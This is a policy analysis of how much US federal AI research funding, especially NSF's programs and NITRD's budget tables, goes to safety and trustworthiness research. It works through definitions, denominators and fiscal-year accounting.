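# Estimating how much US federal AI research money goes to safety and trustworthiness

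## What the share is a share of

The US government pays for research and development in artificial intelligence (AI) through about twenty agencies, including the Department of Energy, the National Institutes of Health and the research offices of the armed services. They reported about $3.9 billion in funding for fiscal year (FY) 2024, which ended on September 30, 2024. Some of that money goes to making AI systems safe, dependable, understandable, private or fair, rather than more capable, but no agency publishes how much.

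Published estimates for a single agency, the National Science Foundation (NSF), range from about 2.5% to about 18%. Both figures come from one analysis, *Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group in Washington. The low figure comes from dividing about $20 million a year for NSF programs devoted to trustworthy AI by nearly $800 million a year for all NSF research and development in AI. *Trust Issues* doesn't tie either sum to a particular fiscal year. The high figure is the share of AI grant money from NSF's computing directorate, over FY2018 to FY2022, that went to projects with at least a partial trustworthiness aim. The Federation saw no overall trend across those five years, so the sevenfold gap has more to do with counting rules than with changes in what NSF funded.

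Official reporting does not show how much AI research money goes to safety, because safety has no budget line of its own. An NSF (2023) fact sheet says the agency supports fairness, reliability, safety and security "across all areas of AI". Total federal funding for AI research is also hard to track. SCSP (2024), a think tank on technology and national security, attributes this to a lack of standardized and timely reporting, and says stopgap budgets make the problem worse.

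The share itself is a simple fraction:

**share = money for safety or trustworthiness research ÷ money for all AI research**

The share depends on which research an estimator counts in the numerator, which total they use as the denominator, and which fiscal year and stage of the budget the two amounts come from. Two careful estimators can differ on all of these and get answers several times apart without either making a mistake.

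Five bodies supply most of the relevant figures:

- The Networking and Information Technology Research and Development program (NITRD) collects agencies' computing research budgets and reports them to Congress each year under twelve subject categories.
- NSF funds university research across the sciences, and NSF's *AI Impacts* puts its part of federal support for AI research at US colleges and universities at roughly 25%.
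- The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays companies and universities to attempt risky technical projects for the military.
- The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) does similar work for the intelligence agencies; it takes part in NITRD but has no row in the budget tables.
- The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, develops measurements and technical standards, including the definition of trustworthy AI on which the Federation of American Scientists relied most.

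### Which research counts

That definition comes from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, guidance for organizations that build or use AI. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (NIST, 2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. Such a system is valid and reliable, meaning it does its intended job correctly and dependably. It does not endanger people, property or the environment, and it can resist attacks and recover from mishaps. Its makers are open about it and accountable for what it does, and its users can understand how and why it reached an output. It also protects privacy and treats people fairly, which includes managing harmful bias.

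NIST's list describes characteristics of AI systems, but budgets fund research projects, so an estimator has to decide what kind of research corresponds to each characteristic. The table shows these matches for two definitions. AI safety research, the narrower one, includes only work that aims to prevent harmful failures or misuse. Trustworthy AI research, the broader one, includes work on any of NIST's characteristics.

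| Kind of research | What the work tries to achieve | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keep a system from endangering life, health, property or the environment | Yes | Yes |
| Security | Withstand attacks such as altered inputs, poisoned training data or theft of the model | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | Hold performance steady when circumstances change | If the failure would do harm | Yes |
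| Assurance | Test and verify a system until there is justified confidence that it will behave as required | If the tests look for harmful failures | Yes |
| Interpretability | Show how and why a system reached an output | If the purpose is to catch harmful failures | Yes |
| Privacy | Let a system learn without exposing the people in its data | No | Yes |
| Fairness | Find and reduce harmful bias | No | Yes |

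The boundaries between several of these categories are less clear than a table can show. NIST separates explainability, which concerns the mechanisms inside a system, from interpretability, which concerns what an output means for the system's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists merged the two. It also merged robustness with safety, in a category that covers unfamiliar conditions, hostile inputs and the search for ways a system might fail. That is a reasonable way to sort abstracts, but no one can get a figure for safety alone from the results.

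Accuracy causes a bigger problem because NIST treats it as part of being valid and reliable, and most research on AI capability tries to make systems more accurate at something. Counting every gain in accuracy as trustworthiness would include much of the denominator in the numerator. The Federation of American Scientists avoided this by creating separate categories for capability and application research. Capability research aims mainly to make AI better at a task, and the category also includes general resources such as university computing clusters. Application research uses existing AI methods to study another field's questions, such as testing a climate hypothesis on rainfall and temperature records.

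The characteristics can also conflict. NIST gives the example of privacy techniques that lower accuracy when data are sparse, which affects decisions about fairness. A grant may advance one characteristic, set back another, and still count in full toward the share.

The list may change as well. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. The notice does not mention the fairness characteristic, so it is unclear whether NIST will change it. If NIST dropped or narrowed it, anyone using NIST's list to estimate the share would report a lower figure for the same grants.

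### Three grants

Suppose a computer scientist applies for a grant to defend an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, against pictures that an attacker has altered slightly so that the program mislabels them. Nearly everyone would count this grant. NIST lists such adversarial examples among the common security concerns, and the Federation of American Scientists' robustness and safety category includes resistance to adversarial inputs. The grant also fits the narrow definition, since its purpose is to stop a deliberate attack. A sorter might call it capability research with robustness as a secondary aim, but only if the abstract presented the method mainly as a way to raise benchmark scores.

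For example, a hospital group might have a grant to make a model that reads scans explain its output to the doctor. The broad definition includes this work because explainability is on NIST's list. A count by primary aim would put it under interpretability if the group describes the project as developing a new technique for explaining models. If the group describes it as applying an existing technique to a medical question, it would go under application, with interpretability second. People would also disagree about whether it fits the narrow definition. A doctor who can see the reason for a diagnosis may catch an error that would have hurt a patient, which is a safety benefit in NIST's sense, but someone concerned with large-scale failure or misuse of general-purpose systems would leave the grant out.

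The hardest of the three to classify is a robotics laboratory's project to train a warehouse robot to fail less often. NIST defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions, so the broad definition seems to cover the project. But dropping fewer parcels also makes the robot better at its job, so the Federation's categories would probably place the grant under capability. The exception would be training the robot to cope with unfamiliar surroundings, which counts as robustness. Under the narrow definition, the kind of failure matters, because a collision with a worker is a hazard rather than a nuisance like a dropped parcel. NITRD also instructs agencies to report research on robots under robotics, even when the robots use machine vision, so this grant may fall outside the official AI category.

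A strict reader might therefore count only one of the three grants, while a generous reader might count all of them. If the three grants were the same size and no other grant in the portfolio could count, the generous reader's share would be three times the strict reader's.

The gap widens further if secondary aims count. Congress created the National AI Research Institutes, a network of university-led centers that NSF and other agencies fund. NITRD notes that the law requires the institutes to address the "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications" of AI research. An estimator who accepts any stated aim could therefore count every institute in full, including those that mainly pursue agriculture or education, while one who goes by the main aim would count few of them. NITRD reports that NSF's enacted FY2024 funding for the institutes was $52.3 million, more than twice the $20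 million a year for the named trustworthiness programs.

### Which total

The choice of denominator can change the share a lot, even when the numerator is agreed. Agencies report work whose main subject is AI under NITRD's AI category, known as "core AI". They also identify AI work within the other eleven categories, such as robotics or data analysis, and this work is the "AI crosscut". The newest tables, in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), list NSF's actual FY2024 amounts as $550 million for core AI and $274.9 million for the crosscut, out of $2,014.7 million for all of its computing research.

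The $20 million for named programs serves to illustrate the effect, although it does not belong to FY2024 in particular.

| Denominator (NSF, FY2024 actual) | Amount | $20 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI | $550.0 million | 3.6% |
| Core AI plus AI crosscut | $824.9 million | 2.4% |
| All NITRD computing research | $2,014.7 million | 1.0% |

Core AI plus crosscut is the best denominator when the numerator draws on the whole agency. If the denominator were core AI alone, a robotics or medical grant could be counted in the numerator but not in the denominator, which would make the share too high.

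Government-wide totals leave out classified programs, as Federal Budget IQ's *Federal AI and IT Research and Development Spending Analysis* points out, so any share for defense or intelligence work describes only the public part of it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026) reproduces the government's definitions of three kinds of R&D: basic research seeks new knowledge without a specific application in view, applied research seeks knowledge for a practical aim, and experimental development uses existing knowledge to produce or improve products and processes. Budget tables for "AI R&D" include development, so their totals are larger than a total for research alone.

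A recent name change has not altered the totals. Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* that President Trump signed an order on September 29, 2026, making "Super Intelligence" the federal term for AI in official documents. NITRD already uses the term for its AI working group and its budget dashboard. According to passages quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so agencies should keep counting the same work for now. The order also asks the President's science adviser to propose a new legal definition, which could later change which work is counted.

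### Which year, and which stage of the budget

The federal fiscal year runs from October 1 to September 30 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends. For each fiscal year, the President first sends Congress a budget request. Congress then passes appropriations, which set the enacted amounts and give agencies budget authority, the legal power to sign contracts and award grants. After the year ends, agencies report the actual amounts.

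Tables often put figures from different stages of the budget process side by side. NITRD uses final budget authority for FY2024, estimates from enacted appropriations for FY2025, and the President's request for FY2026. In its tables, NSF's core AI money falls from $549.4 million in FY2025 to $412.0 million in FY2026. If safety funding stayed at $20 million, its share would rise from 3.6% to 4.9%. But Congress did not adopt the request, so the 4.9% would be a share of a budget that never took effect. The Congressional Research Service calculated that NSF as a whole received 124% more for FY2026 than the President had requested, only 3% below its FY2025 level. NITRD published its tables in May 2026, after Congress had passed NSF's appropriation, but they still show the request.

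Actual amounts can differ from enacted ones too. Congress lets the Defense Department commit its research money over two years, so the department's actual figure for FY2024 may include money that Congress appropriated for FY2023. Supplemental funds and transfers between accounts also cause differences. Congress kept government funding for FY2025 at FY2024 levels, yet the official estimate of all federal R&D for FY2025, $192.2 billion, was 5% below the actual figure for FY2024. The Congressional Research Service listed several possible reasons but could not determine which applied.

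Safety's share in a given year also depends on how an agency records grants that last several years. For example, an agency might commit $20 million to AI grants every year from FY2025 to FY2028 and, in FY2025, approve a single safety project worth $1.2 million over four years. If it commits the whole sum at the start, safety's share is 6% in FY2025 and zero in each of the next three years. If it commits $300,000 a year, the share is 1.5% every year. Over the four years, the share is 1.5% either way ($1.2 million out of $80 million). Under the first arrangement, the FY2025 figure alone would overstate the average fourfold, and the FY2026 figure alone would suggest that the agency funded no safety research. Averaging over several years removes most of this distortion, as long as multi-year awards are counted the same way in the numerator and the denominator.

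## What the official budget tables show

NITRD's yearly supplement to the President's budget is the closest thing to a government-wide account of AI research money. Its tables divide the money by agency and by subject, but none of the twelve subject categories is safety, so the tables can set only very wide limits on safety's share. In the FY2025 request, the five categories most likely to hold safety work make up about 68% of the AI total, and safety research could account for anywhere from none to all of that amount.

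### How agencies sort their research

NITRD instructs agencies to report each activity, such as a research program, under the category "most specific to that activity". The full cost goes into that one category. If that category isn't AI, the agency also estimates the AI portion for the crosscut. For example, a $10 million robotics program that includes $3 million of AI research would add $10 million to robotics, $3 million to the crosscut and nothing to core AI.

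These rules scatter safety work across categories, because the categories follow technical fields and safety problems come up in most fields. The table lists the five categories where such work is most likely to be counted and the AI funding agencies requested in each for FY2025. The amounts come from the November 2024 supplement, NITRD (2024).

| Category | Safety-related work that belongs there | AI money, FY2025 request |
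|---|---|---|
| AI (core AI) | Weaknesses peculiar to AI, such as flaws in a system's goals that an attacker could exploit | $1,954.5 million |
| Cyber security and privacy | AI that helps to defend computers and networks | $93.5 million |
| Software productivity, sustainability and quality | Assurance that software has few defects and vulnerabilities | $87.7 million |
| Intelligent robotics and autonomous systems | Safe interaction between people and robots | $77.4 million |
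| Computing-enabled networked physical systems (computers that sense and control equipment) | Assured autonomy, meaning justified confidence in machines that act without an operator | $59.3 million |

Agencies do not always follow this scheme. Assured autonomy is an emphasis of the networked physical systems category, but DARPA reported its Assured Autonomy program under AI. It also split its Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception program between AI and large-scale data management. Because DARPA reports no AI crosscut, the federal total for AI R&D omits the part of that program's funding reported under data management.

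The line between AI and cybersecurity has also become less clear. The instructions place research on weaknesses unique to AI under AI, and research that uses AI for cybersecurity under cybersecurity. However, NITRD's May 2026 supplement lists countering AI-driven cyber threats under AI and emphasizes secure AI under cybersecurity. Two agencies could therefore reasonably report similar projects under different categories.

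### What the FY2025 request allows

Agencies requested $3,316.1 million for AI R&D in FY2025. Core AI was $1,954.5 million, or 58.9%, and the tables do not divide it further. AI work in the other four categories added $317.9 million, or 9.6%. The safety share could range from zero, if none of the money in these five categories went to safety, to 68.5% ($2,272.4 million), if all of it did.

The true figure must be well below the top of that range. Core AI includes general machine vision, language-processing algorithms and neural-network chips, and most of this work is capability research. The four smaller categories also include much work with other aims. In NITRD's November 2024 supplement, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) accounts for $68.3 million of the $87.7 million for AI in software quality. The Energy Department's office for energy efficiency and renewable energy accounts for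 $28.0 million of the $59.3 million for AI in networked physical systems. Some of this may be safety research, but the category names are poor evidence of that.

The share going to trustworthy AI research in the broad sense could exceed 68.5%. This research includes privacy-preserving methods, which NITRD places under large-scale data management as well as cyber security. Agencies requested $493.0 million for AI in data management, and adding all of it would raise the upper limit to 83.4%.

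The lower limit is easier to improve, because agencies explained any change of more than $10 million between their enacted FY2024 budgets and their FY2025 requests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, requested $30.0 million more for AI. It planned to start building computing infrastructure for attacking and defending leading AI systems in tests, known as red-teaming and blue-teaming. The tests would cover uses that affect safety, such as critical infrastructure and physical security. If testing infrastructure counts as safety research, this item alone brings the share of the FY2025 request to at least 0.9%.

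Other explanations mix safety with different kinds of work. The Department of Homeland Security attributed $16 million of its increase to a group of topics that included AI security and assurance, general software assurance and data security. The Energy Department's $28.8 million increase for AI covered trustworthy AI, privacy technology, computational science and graduate fellowships. Both amounts are also changes from the year before, so they leave out what the agencies were already spending.

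### Goals without amounts

NITRD's November 2024 supplement lists nine strategic priorities for AI research. The third concerns ethical, legal and societal implications, the fourth is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems, and the sixth concerns measurement and standards. Trustworthy AI research in the broad sense would therefore fall under at least three priorities, but the supplement gives no amount for any of the nine. NITRD also says that its accounting aligns AI investments with the strategies in the 2019 national plan for AI research, though the accompanying tables give amounts only by agency and category.

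Earlier supplements have the same layout. The supplements for FY2020 (NITRD, 2019), FY2022 (NITRD, 2021) and FY2023 (NITRD) all describe their figures as funding by agency and program component area. The FY2024 entry on NITRD's web page of past editions, *Supplement to the President's Budget*, does too.

The government also published a progress report on trustworthy AI research for 2020 to 2024. *New Report Shows Increasing Investments by Federal Government Entities in Artificial Intelligence* (Petersen, 2024) opens its account of that report with the $3.1 billion that agencies requested for FY2024. Like the totals in the supplements, this figure covers all AI R&D.

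Agencies have already done part of the sorting needed to divide the budget by goal. NITRD's *FY2025 IWG Priorities and Associated Programs/Activities* (2024) matches programs to the priorities of its interagency working groups, the committees in which agencies coordinate research. If the budget tables used the same headings, they would give at least a rough amount for safety, though they would need a rule to avoid double counting programs that serve several priorities.

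Federal law may call for more detail than NITRD provides. The law on the annual report, as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, calls for funding levels "for each Program Component Area and research area". NITRD reports funding by its twelve program component areas. It is debatable whether AI safety is a "research area" under that law, but the phrase suggests that Congress wanted a finer breakdown than twelve categories.

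### The newest figures

The May 2026 supplement extends the series to the FY2026 request. Applying the same calculation to NITRD's new tables gives upper limits close to the one for the FY2025 request.

| | FY2024 actual | FY2025 estimated | FY2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core AI | $2,237.0 million | $2,357.4 million | $1,834.0 million |
| AI in cyber security, software quality, robotics and networked physical systems | $319.1 million | $407.2 million | $158.6 million |
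| AI in the remaining seven categories | $1,355.2 million | $1,426.7 million | $830.2 million |
| All AI R&D | $3,911.3 million | $4,191.3 million | $2,822.8 million |
| Share if everything in the first two rows were safety research | 65.4% | 66.0% | 70.6% |

The limit is higher for FY2026 because the President's request would have cut the AI crosscut by 46% from the FY2025 estimate but core AI by only 22%, making core AI a larger share of a smaller total. The increase is therefore not a sign of more safety research.

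NITRD does not appear to have published a supplement for FY2027 yet. The web page that lists past editions doesn't show one, but this is weak evidence because the page also omits the FY2026 edition. The FY2026 supplement came out a year after the President sent Congress that year's budget on May 2, 2025. Harvard University's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026) dates from April 2026, so a similar delay would put the FY2027 supplement in the spring of 2027.

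### Why the years do not line up

Tracking safety's share over time requires a consistent denominator, and NITRD's AI totals are not consistent. The AI category dates from FY2020. Agencies previously reported AI research under other headings, so there is no comparable AI total from before the FY2020 supplement. When NITRD created the category, it also rewrote the one for human-computer interaction to remove the overlap. NITRD lists further changes since then, including new definitions for most categories in FY2023.

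The coverage of defense research has changed too. NITRD says the AI series began as an account of nondefense research, and it still describes its budget dashboard as covering nondefense investments. But the FY2025 request of $3,316.1 million includes $676.1 million (20%) for the Defense Department, including DARPA. Comparing the full request with an early nondefense total would make the addition of defense research look like growth. Without the Defense Department, the request is $2,640.0 million.

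Even with defense included, the totals leave out some research. The National Security Agency takes part in NITRD, but neither it nor IARPA has a row in the tables, and NITRD does not list the NSA among the offices that make up the Defense Department's figure. The gap affects security research in particular. NITRD's November 2024 supplement mentions TrojAI, an IARPA and NIST project to detect hidden attacks planted in AI systems, but gives no budget figure for IARPA. People outside government also cannot tell whether the missing classified programs contain a higher or lower proportion of safety work than the public ones.

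The amount reported for a single year can also change a great deal from one supplement to the next. In November 2024, NITRD put enacted AI funding for FY2024 at $3,013.2 million, including supplemental funds. In May 2026, it put the actual amount for that year at $3,911.3 million, 30% more. The Energy Department (without NNSA), NSF and NIH account for about $646 million of the $898 million difference. If a safety program's budget stayed the same, the revision would reduce its share of FY2024 AI funding by 23%.

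Part of the revision seems to come from a change in how NIH counts. In the November 2024 tables, AI makes up 30.5% of NIH's spending on data management in FY2023, FY2024 and FY2025, even though those are actual, enacted and requested amounts respectively. In the May 2026 tables, it makes up 40.3% in all three years. NIH most likely applied a fixed percentage to the whole category instead of adding up projects, and later raised the percentage. On FY2024 spending, the increase would add about $130 million to the federal AI total without any new AI projects. If NIH did use a fixed percentage, no one could trace the crosscut figure back to a list of grants and check which of them concern safety.

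Supplemental money, which Congress provides outside the regular appropriations, causes a smaller problem. In November 2024, NITRD recorded $47.5 million of it for AI at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in FY2023 and $4.9 million in FY2024. The May 2026 supplement lists the same two amounts under FY2024 and FY2025. They are probably the same funds. If so, anyone who took FY2023 from the earlier edition and FY2024 from the later one would count the $47.5 million twice.

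The last figure in the series is the FY2026 request, which would have cut AI R&D by $1,368.5 million, or 33%, from the FY2025 estimate. NIH and NSF account for $890.1 million of that cut, or 65%. George Mason University reports that Congress kept NIH, like NSF, at around its FY2025 level, so much of the apparent fall in AI research never happened. NITRD says that actual and estimated amounts tend to exceed requests in high-priority fields because agencies fund more proposals than they planned. The FY2025 figures fit that pattern, with a request of $3,316.1 million and a later estimate of $4,191.3 million.

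For these reasons, the safest denominator is the actual amount for a past year from the newest supplement, which at present means FY2024.

### A new description of the AI category

The official description of AI research has changed along with the figures. The older version, which NITRD gave agencies for compiling their FY2026 budgets, begins with "responsible research in AI" and then lists ethical, legal and societal implications, followed by "ensuring safety and security". The May 2026 supplement instead describes research that complements industry's investments and helps the United States achieve global dominance in AI. It drops ethical, legal and societal implications from the list and replaces safety and security with "AI security and resilience".

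The category still covers some safety research. Under security and resilience, NITRD now includes the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems. Controllability concerns whether people can stop or correct a system, and steerability whether they can direct its behavior. Both are closer to the narrow definition of AI safety research than much of what "responsible research" could cover. The new text also mentions data exposure, manipulation of models and adversarial attacks, which would count as security research under either definition.

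The new description omits more of what the broad definition covers. Fairness has no obvious place in it, since the old description covered fairness only through ethics and societal implications. NITRD made similar changes to other categories. It removed "trustworthiness" from its description of cyber security research, and "trust" and "transparency" from its description of research on advanced computing systems. Its description of robotics research now refers repeatedly to physical safety.

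An amount for security and resilience alone would still leave out some of the safety research within core AI, because safety-related work appears in at least four of the category's six focus areas. NITRD groups work to make AI more robust with work on perception, learning and planning. It puts the mitigation of AI risks under collaboration between people and AI, and evaluation under standards.

The new wording should not affect the FY2026 figures much, because agencies compiled them under the old definition. It may affect later years' figures if program managers sort their projects differently or describe them in new terms. A fairness project once counted as core AI might move to another category or disappear from the AI total, and the data would not show whether the research had ended or had only been relabeled.

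The switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence" should leave budget totals comparable until the government adopts a new legal definition. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that agencies do not have to revise contracts, grants or other historical documents, and that the President's science adviser has 60 days to propose a new definition.

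NITRD also applies the new term to past work, and now says that its working group formed in 2018 to coordinate "SI R&D". Anyone searching federal documents for AI research will have to use both the old and new terms. The new one will also bring in unrelated results, because researchers use "superintelligence" for a system that surpasses people at every kind of thinking. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* also predicts this confusion.

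### What NITRD already does for wireless research

NITRD could report safety spending without adding a thirteenth category by treating it like advanced wireless, which is a sub-category of communication networks. Agencies report their network research as usual and then state how much of it is mainly for advanced wireless. NITRD has collected these amounts since the FY2021 supplement. In the newest tables, ten agencies and offices report a combined $363.3 million for FY2024, $741.8 million for FY2025 and a request of $173.6 million for FY2026.

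The wireless figures have been revised less than the AI totals. The actual amount for FY2024 is only 4% below the enacted amount NITRD published earlier. One reason may be that a program counts if wireless is its main purpose, so no one has to estimate what percentage of other categories is wireless.

A safety sub-category could work the same way, with agencies reporting the part of core AI funding whose main purpose is to prevent harmful failures or misuse. Agencies would have to agree on a definition, and the figure would miss projects with safety as a secondary aim, as well as safety work in robotics and the other categories. These problems are common in research budgeting, and the federal nanotechnology program has long had a category for safety research.

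NITRD's reporting on AI has become less detailed. The November 2024 supplement had a separate table for the National AI Research Institutes, which listed FY2025 requests from four agencies totaling $72.3 million. The May 2026 supplement has no such table and refers readers to NSF's website instead.

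## Adding up NSF's named programs

An estimator can calculate a single agency's safety spending by adding up its relevant programs. Before each grant competition, NSF publishes a solicitation in which it tells researchers what it wants to fund and how much it expects to spend. The method is to list every program whose stated purpose is safety or trustworthiness, convert each program's total to a yearly amount, add up the amounts and divide by NSF's AI budget.

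In 2023, the Federation of American Scientists compared NSF's named programs with the agency's AI budget, and its figures give the 2.5% share. It mentioned two grant programs, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and Fairness in Artificial Intelligence, and one research institute. This method doesn't require classifying individual grants, but the published totals mix federal money with gifts from private partners and usually cover several years.

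### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* program funded research on the safety of systems with machine-learning components, such as self-driving cars and medical software. Its 2023 solicitation offered $10 million in each of FY2023 and FY2024. NSF expected to make about nine awards each year, with at most five for smaller projects (up to $800,000 over three years) and at most four for larger ones (up to $1.5 million over four years). Nine awards at these maximums would total $10 million.

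The program fits the narrow definition of AI safety research well. NSF wanted to prevent both obvious blunders and systems "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry in research on advanced AI. Applicants had to define safety precisely for their system and provide rigorous evidence that it met that definition. NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving accuracy. It also excluded research on defending systems against attackers, even though the narrow definition covers it.

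In one of the two rounds, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects. Most dealt with robots, vehicles, power systems or other machines that act in the physical world. A Princeton team planned to monitor robots continuously and intervene when necessary, and a University of Virginia team planned to test self-driving software on rare but realistic situations. Two projects, one at Harvard and one run jointly by UCLA and the University of Illinois, dealt mainly with AI that generates content.

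Some of the money was private. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker concerned with risks from advanced AI, recommended a $5 million grant to NSF to pass on to researchers. The solicitation does not split the $20 million between NSF and its partners, but NSF suggested that researchers acknowledge the funding it had received from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a partner foundation. The $5 million was therefore probably part of the $20 million, which would leave $15 million in federal money, or $7.5 million a year.

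NSF has since archived the program, and the solicitation did not provide for any awards after FY2024.

### Fairness in Artificial Intelligence

NSF ran this program with Amazon. It began in 2019 and completed its third round of awards in 2022, according to the Engineering.com article *AI Needs to Learn How to Play Fair* (2022). NSF and Amazon each intended to provide about $10 million over the program's three years, according to NSF's Henry Kautz in Nextgov's *How NSF and Amazon Are Collectively Tackling Artificial Intelligence-Based Bias* (2021). That is about $6.7 million a year, of which $3.3 million was federal.

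The program covered ways to detect bias in data and algorithms, methods for explaining decisions, and mathematical limits on fairness, such as proofs that two standards of fairness cannot both hold. One grantee, Mark Hasegawa-Johnson, worked on speech recognition for a wider range of voices. The whole program counts under the broad definition, but almost none of it counts under the narrow one.

For the third round, NSF (2021) planned to spend $7.6 million on 10 to 12 awards of $600,000 to $1 million each, over up to three years. Amazon Science later reported 13 projects, and NSF put their combined funding at up to $9.5 million. For an earlier round, ExecutiveBiz's *NSF Makes 11 Research Project Grants Under Amazon-Backed Fairness in AI Program* reported 11 projects at nine universities. This was probably the 2021 round, because the topics match those NSF (2021) announced.

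NSF's award records may not treat private money the same way in every program. In its *Notice for Fairness in Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Amazon*, NSF warns that the budgets it lists for Fairness in AI projects cover only its own portion, so halving them to remove Amazon's money would undercount the federal contribution. The records for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems probably include the private gift, because that money passed through NSF, and using those amounts unchanged would then overcount the federal contribution.

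The 2022 awards completed the three rounds that NSF and Amazon had originally planned. The grants lasted up to three years, so most projects from the 2022 round would have finished during 2025 unless NSF extended them.

### TRAILS and the other institutes

The Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law & Society (TRAILS), led by the University of Maryland, is one of the National AI Research Institutes. The Federation noted that one of seven new institutes, TRAILS, focused exclusively on trustworthy AI.

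Its yearly cost is harder to establish because NITRD's tables divide institute funding by agency, not by institute. The National Science and Technology Council's *FY2025 National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* (2024) lists yearly amounts for some institutes that the Department of Agriculture funds, but refers readers to award records for NSF-funded institutes.

The agriculture institutes provide a rough guide to annual funding for TRAILS. An institute led by Washington State University had $8 million in FY2023, a planned $4 million in FY2024 and no request for FY2025. One led by the University of Minnesota had $8 million, nothing and $4 million in the same years. Both average $4 million a year. All 25 institutes together cost federal agencies about $260 million over the three years, or about $3.5 million per institute per year. Assuming $4 million a year for TRAILS therefore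 seems reasonable.

Some of that money may come from other agencies. NIST contributed $4.7 million to the institutes in FY2023 and $1.3 million in FY2024, according to NITRD. Any part that went to TRAILS belongs in a government-wide total but not in NSF's share.

Several other institutes have safety or fairness among their aims. The University of Washington leads one that works on "safe, real-time learning and control" of complex systems and also seeks explainable solutions. Duke University leads one on computing in mobile devices and networks that lists ethics and fairness among its values. A third, led by the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses AI to defend computer networks, which makes computers more secure but doesn't necessarily do the same for AI. Each institute receives $4 million a year, so counting all three in full would add $12 million a year, more than the federal part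 of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The Washington institute has the best case for partial credit, but its published description gives no basis for choosing a percentage.

### How the 2.5% figure works

The Federation's two amounts are both approximate yearly figures:

**$20 million for named programs ÷ $800 million for all NSF AI research = 2.5%**

It did not publish the calculation behind the $20 million figure. The three programs it mentioned total close to that amount if private money is included.

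| Program | Yearly amount | Private part | Federal part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $10.0 million | $2.5 million | $7.5 million |
| Fairness in Artificial Intelligence | $6.7 million | $3.3 million | $3.3 million |
| TRAILS (assumed) | $4.0 million | Treated as zero | $4.0 million |
| Total (before rounding) | $20.7 million | $5.8 million | $14.8 million |

This match could be a coincidence, since other combinations would also add up to about $20 million. If the reconstruction is right, about 28% of the numerator came from outside the government. Dividing the federal part alone by $800 million gives 1.9%.

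The three amounts also belong to different years. NSF made the last planned fairness awards in 2022 and received the first proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023. The $20 million is therefore best understood as the combined yearly rate of programs that only partly overlapped, and NSF may never have committed that much to them in a single year.

### Updating the figure

NSF's budget requests to Congress include a chapter on AI, which gives a different denominator from NITRD's tables. The FY2026 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, lists $635.65 million for AI in the FY2024 current plan, which is how the agency intends to divide money Congress has already provided. The *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists $965.18 million in the FY2025 current plan, the latest NSF has published, and marks FY2026 as "TBD".

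The Federation's $20 million is 2.1% of the FY2025 plan, but that figure is misleading because it counts programs as still making new awards after they had stopped. The next table counts federal money in the year NSF planned to award it. For Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, it uses the planned amounts minus a quarter to exclude the private gift.

| | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $7.5 million | $0 |
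| Fairness in Artificial Intelligence | $0 | $0 |
| TRAILS (assumed) | $4.0 million | $4.0 million |
| Federal total | $11.5 million | $4.0 million |
| NSF's AI funding, current plan | $635.65 million | $965.18 million |
| Share | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Most of the drop comes from the end of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. If AI funding had stayed at its FY2024 level, the FY2025 share would still have been only 0.6%.

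The grants kept supporting research after NSF stopped making awards, so they can also be spread over their lifetimes. At the maximum grant sizes and durations, each round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems provides about $2.8 million a year while all of its projects are running. Two rounds provide $5.7 million a year, of which about $4.3 million is federal. The last fairness round adds about $1.6 million a year if NSF paid half, and TRAILS adds $4 million. The total for FY2025 is about $9.8 million, or 1.0% of NSF's AI funding.

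Counting awards by the year they were made matches the denominator better, because NSF planned to fund Safe Learning-Enabled Systems through standard grants, and it normally commits the full amount of such grants at the start. Spreading the awards over their terms gives a better idea of how much research was under way.

NSF's AI total, the denominator, is also uncertain. It rose 52%, from $635.65 million to $965.18 million, in a year when Congress held government funding at about the previous level. NSF does not explain the increase in either AI chapter, and NITRD's figures for NSF's core AI research were almost unchanged between those years. Some of the increase may therefore come from counting more existing work as AI. NSF also warns that its AI total may overlap with its totals for other subjects, so adding the AI and quantum totals, for example, could count some projects twice.

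For FY2024, NITRD's total for NSF was $824.9 million, 30% higher than the current plan. Dividing by that total lowers the FY2024 share from 1.8% to 1.4%. For FY2025, Federal Budget IQ lists a core AI request of $494 million, about half of NSF's later plan for all AI.

For FY2026 and FY2027, there are only requests. NSF asked for $655.23 million for AI in each year, which is 3% more than the FY2024 plan shown in the earlier chapter but 32% less than the FY2025 plan shown in the later one.

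The FY2026 request would also have moved AI money away from the computing directorate, which ran both grant programs. The directorate's AI funding would have fallen from $342.18 million in the FY2024 plan to $284.54 million, and its share of NSF's AI total from 54% to 43%. Biology's AI funding would have risen from $20 million to $50 million.

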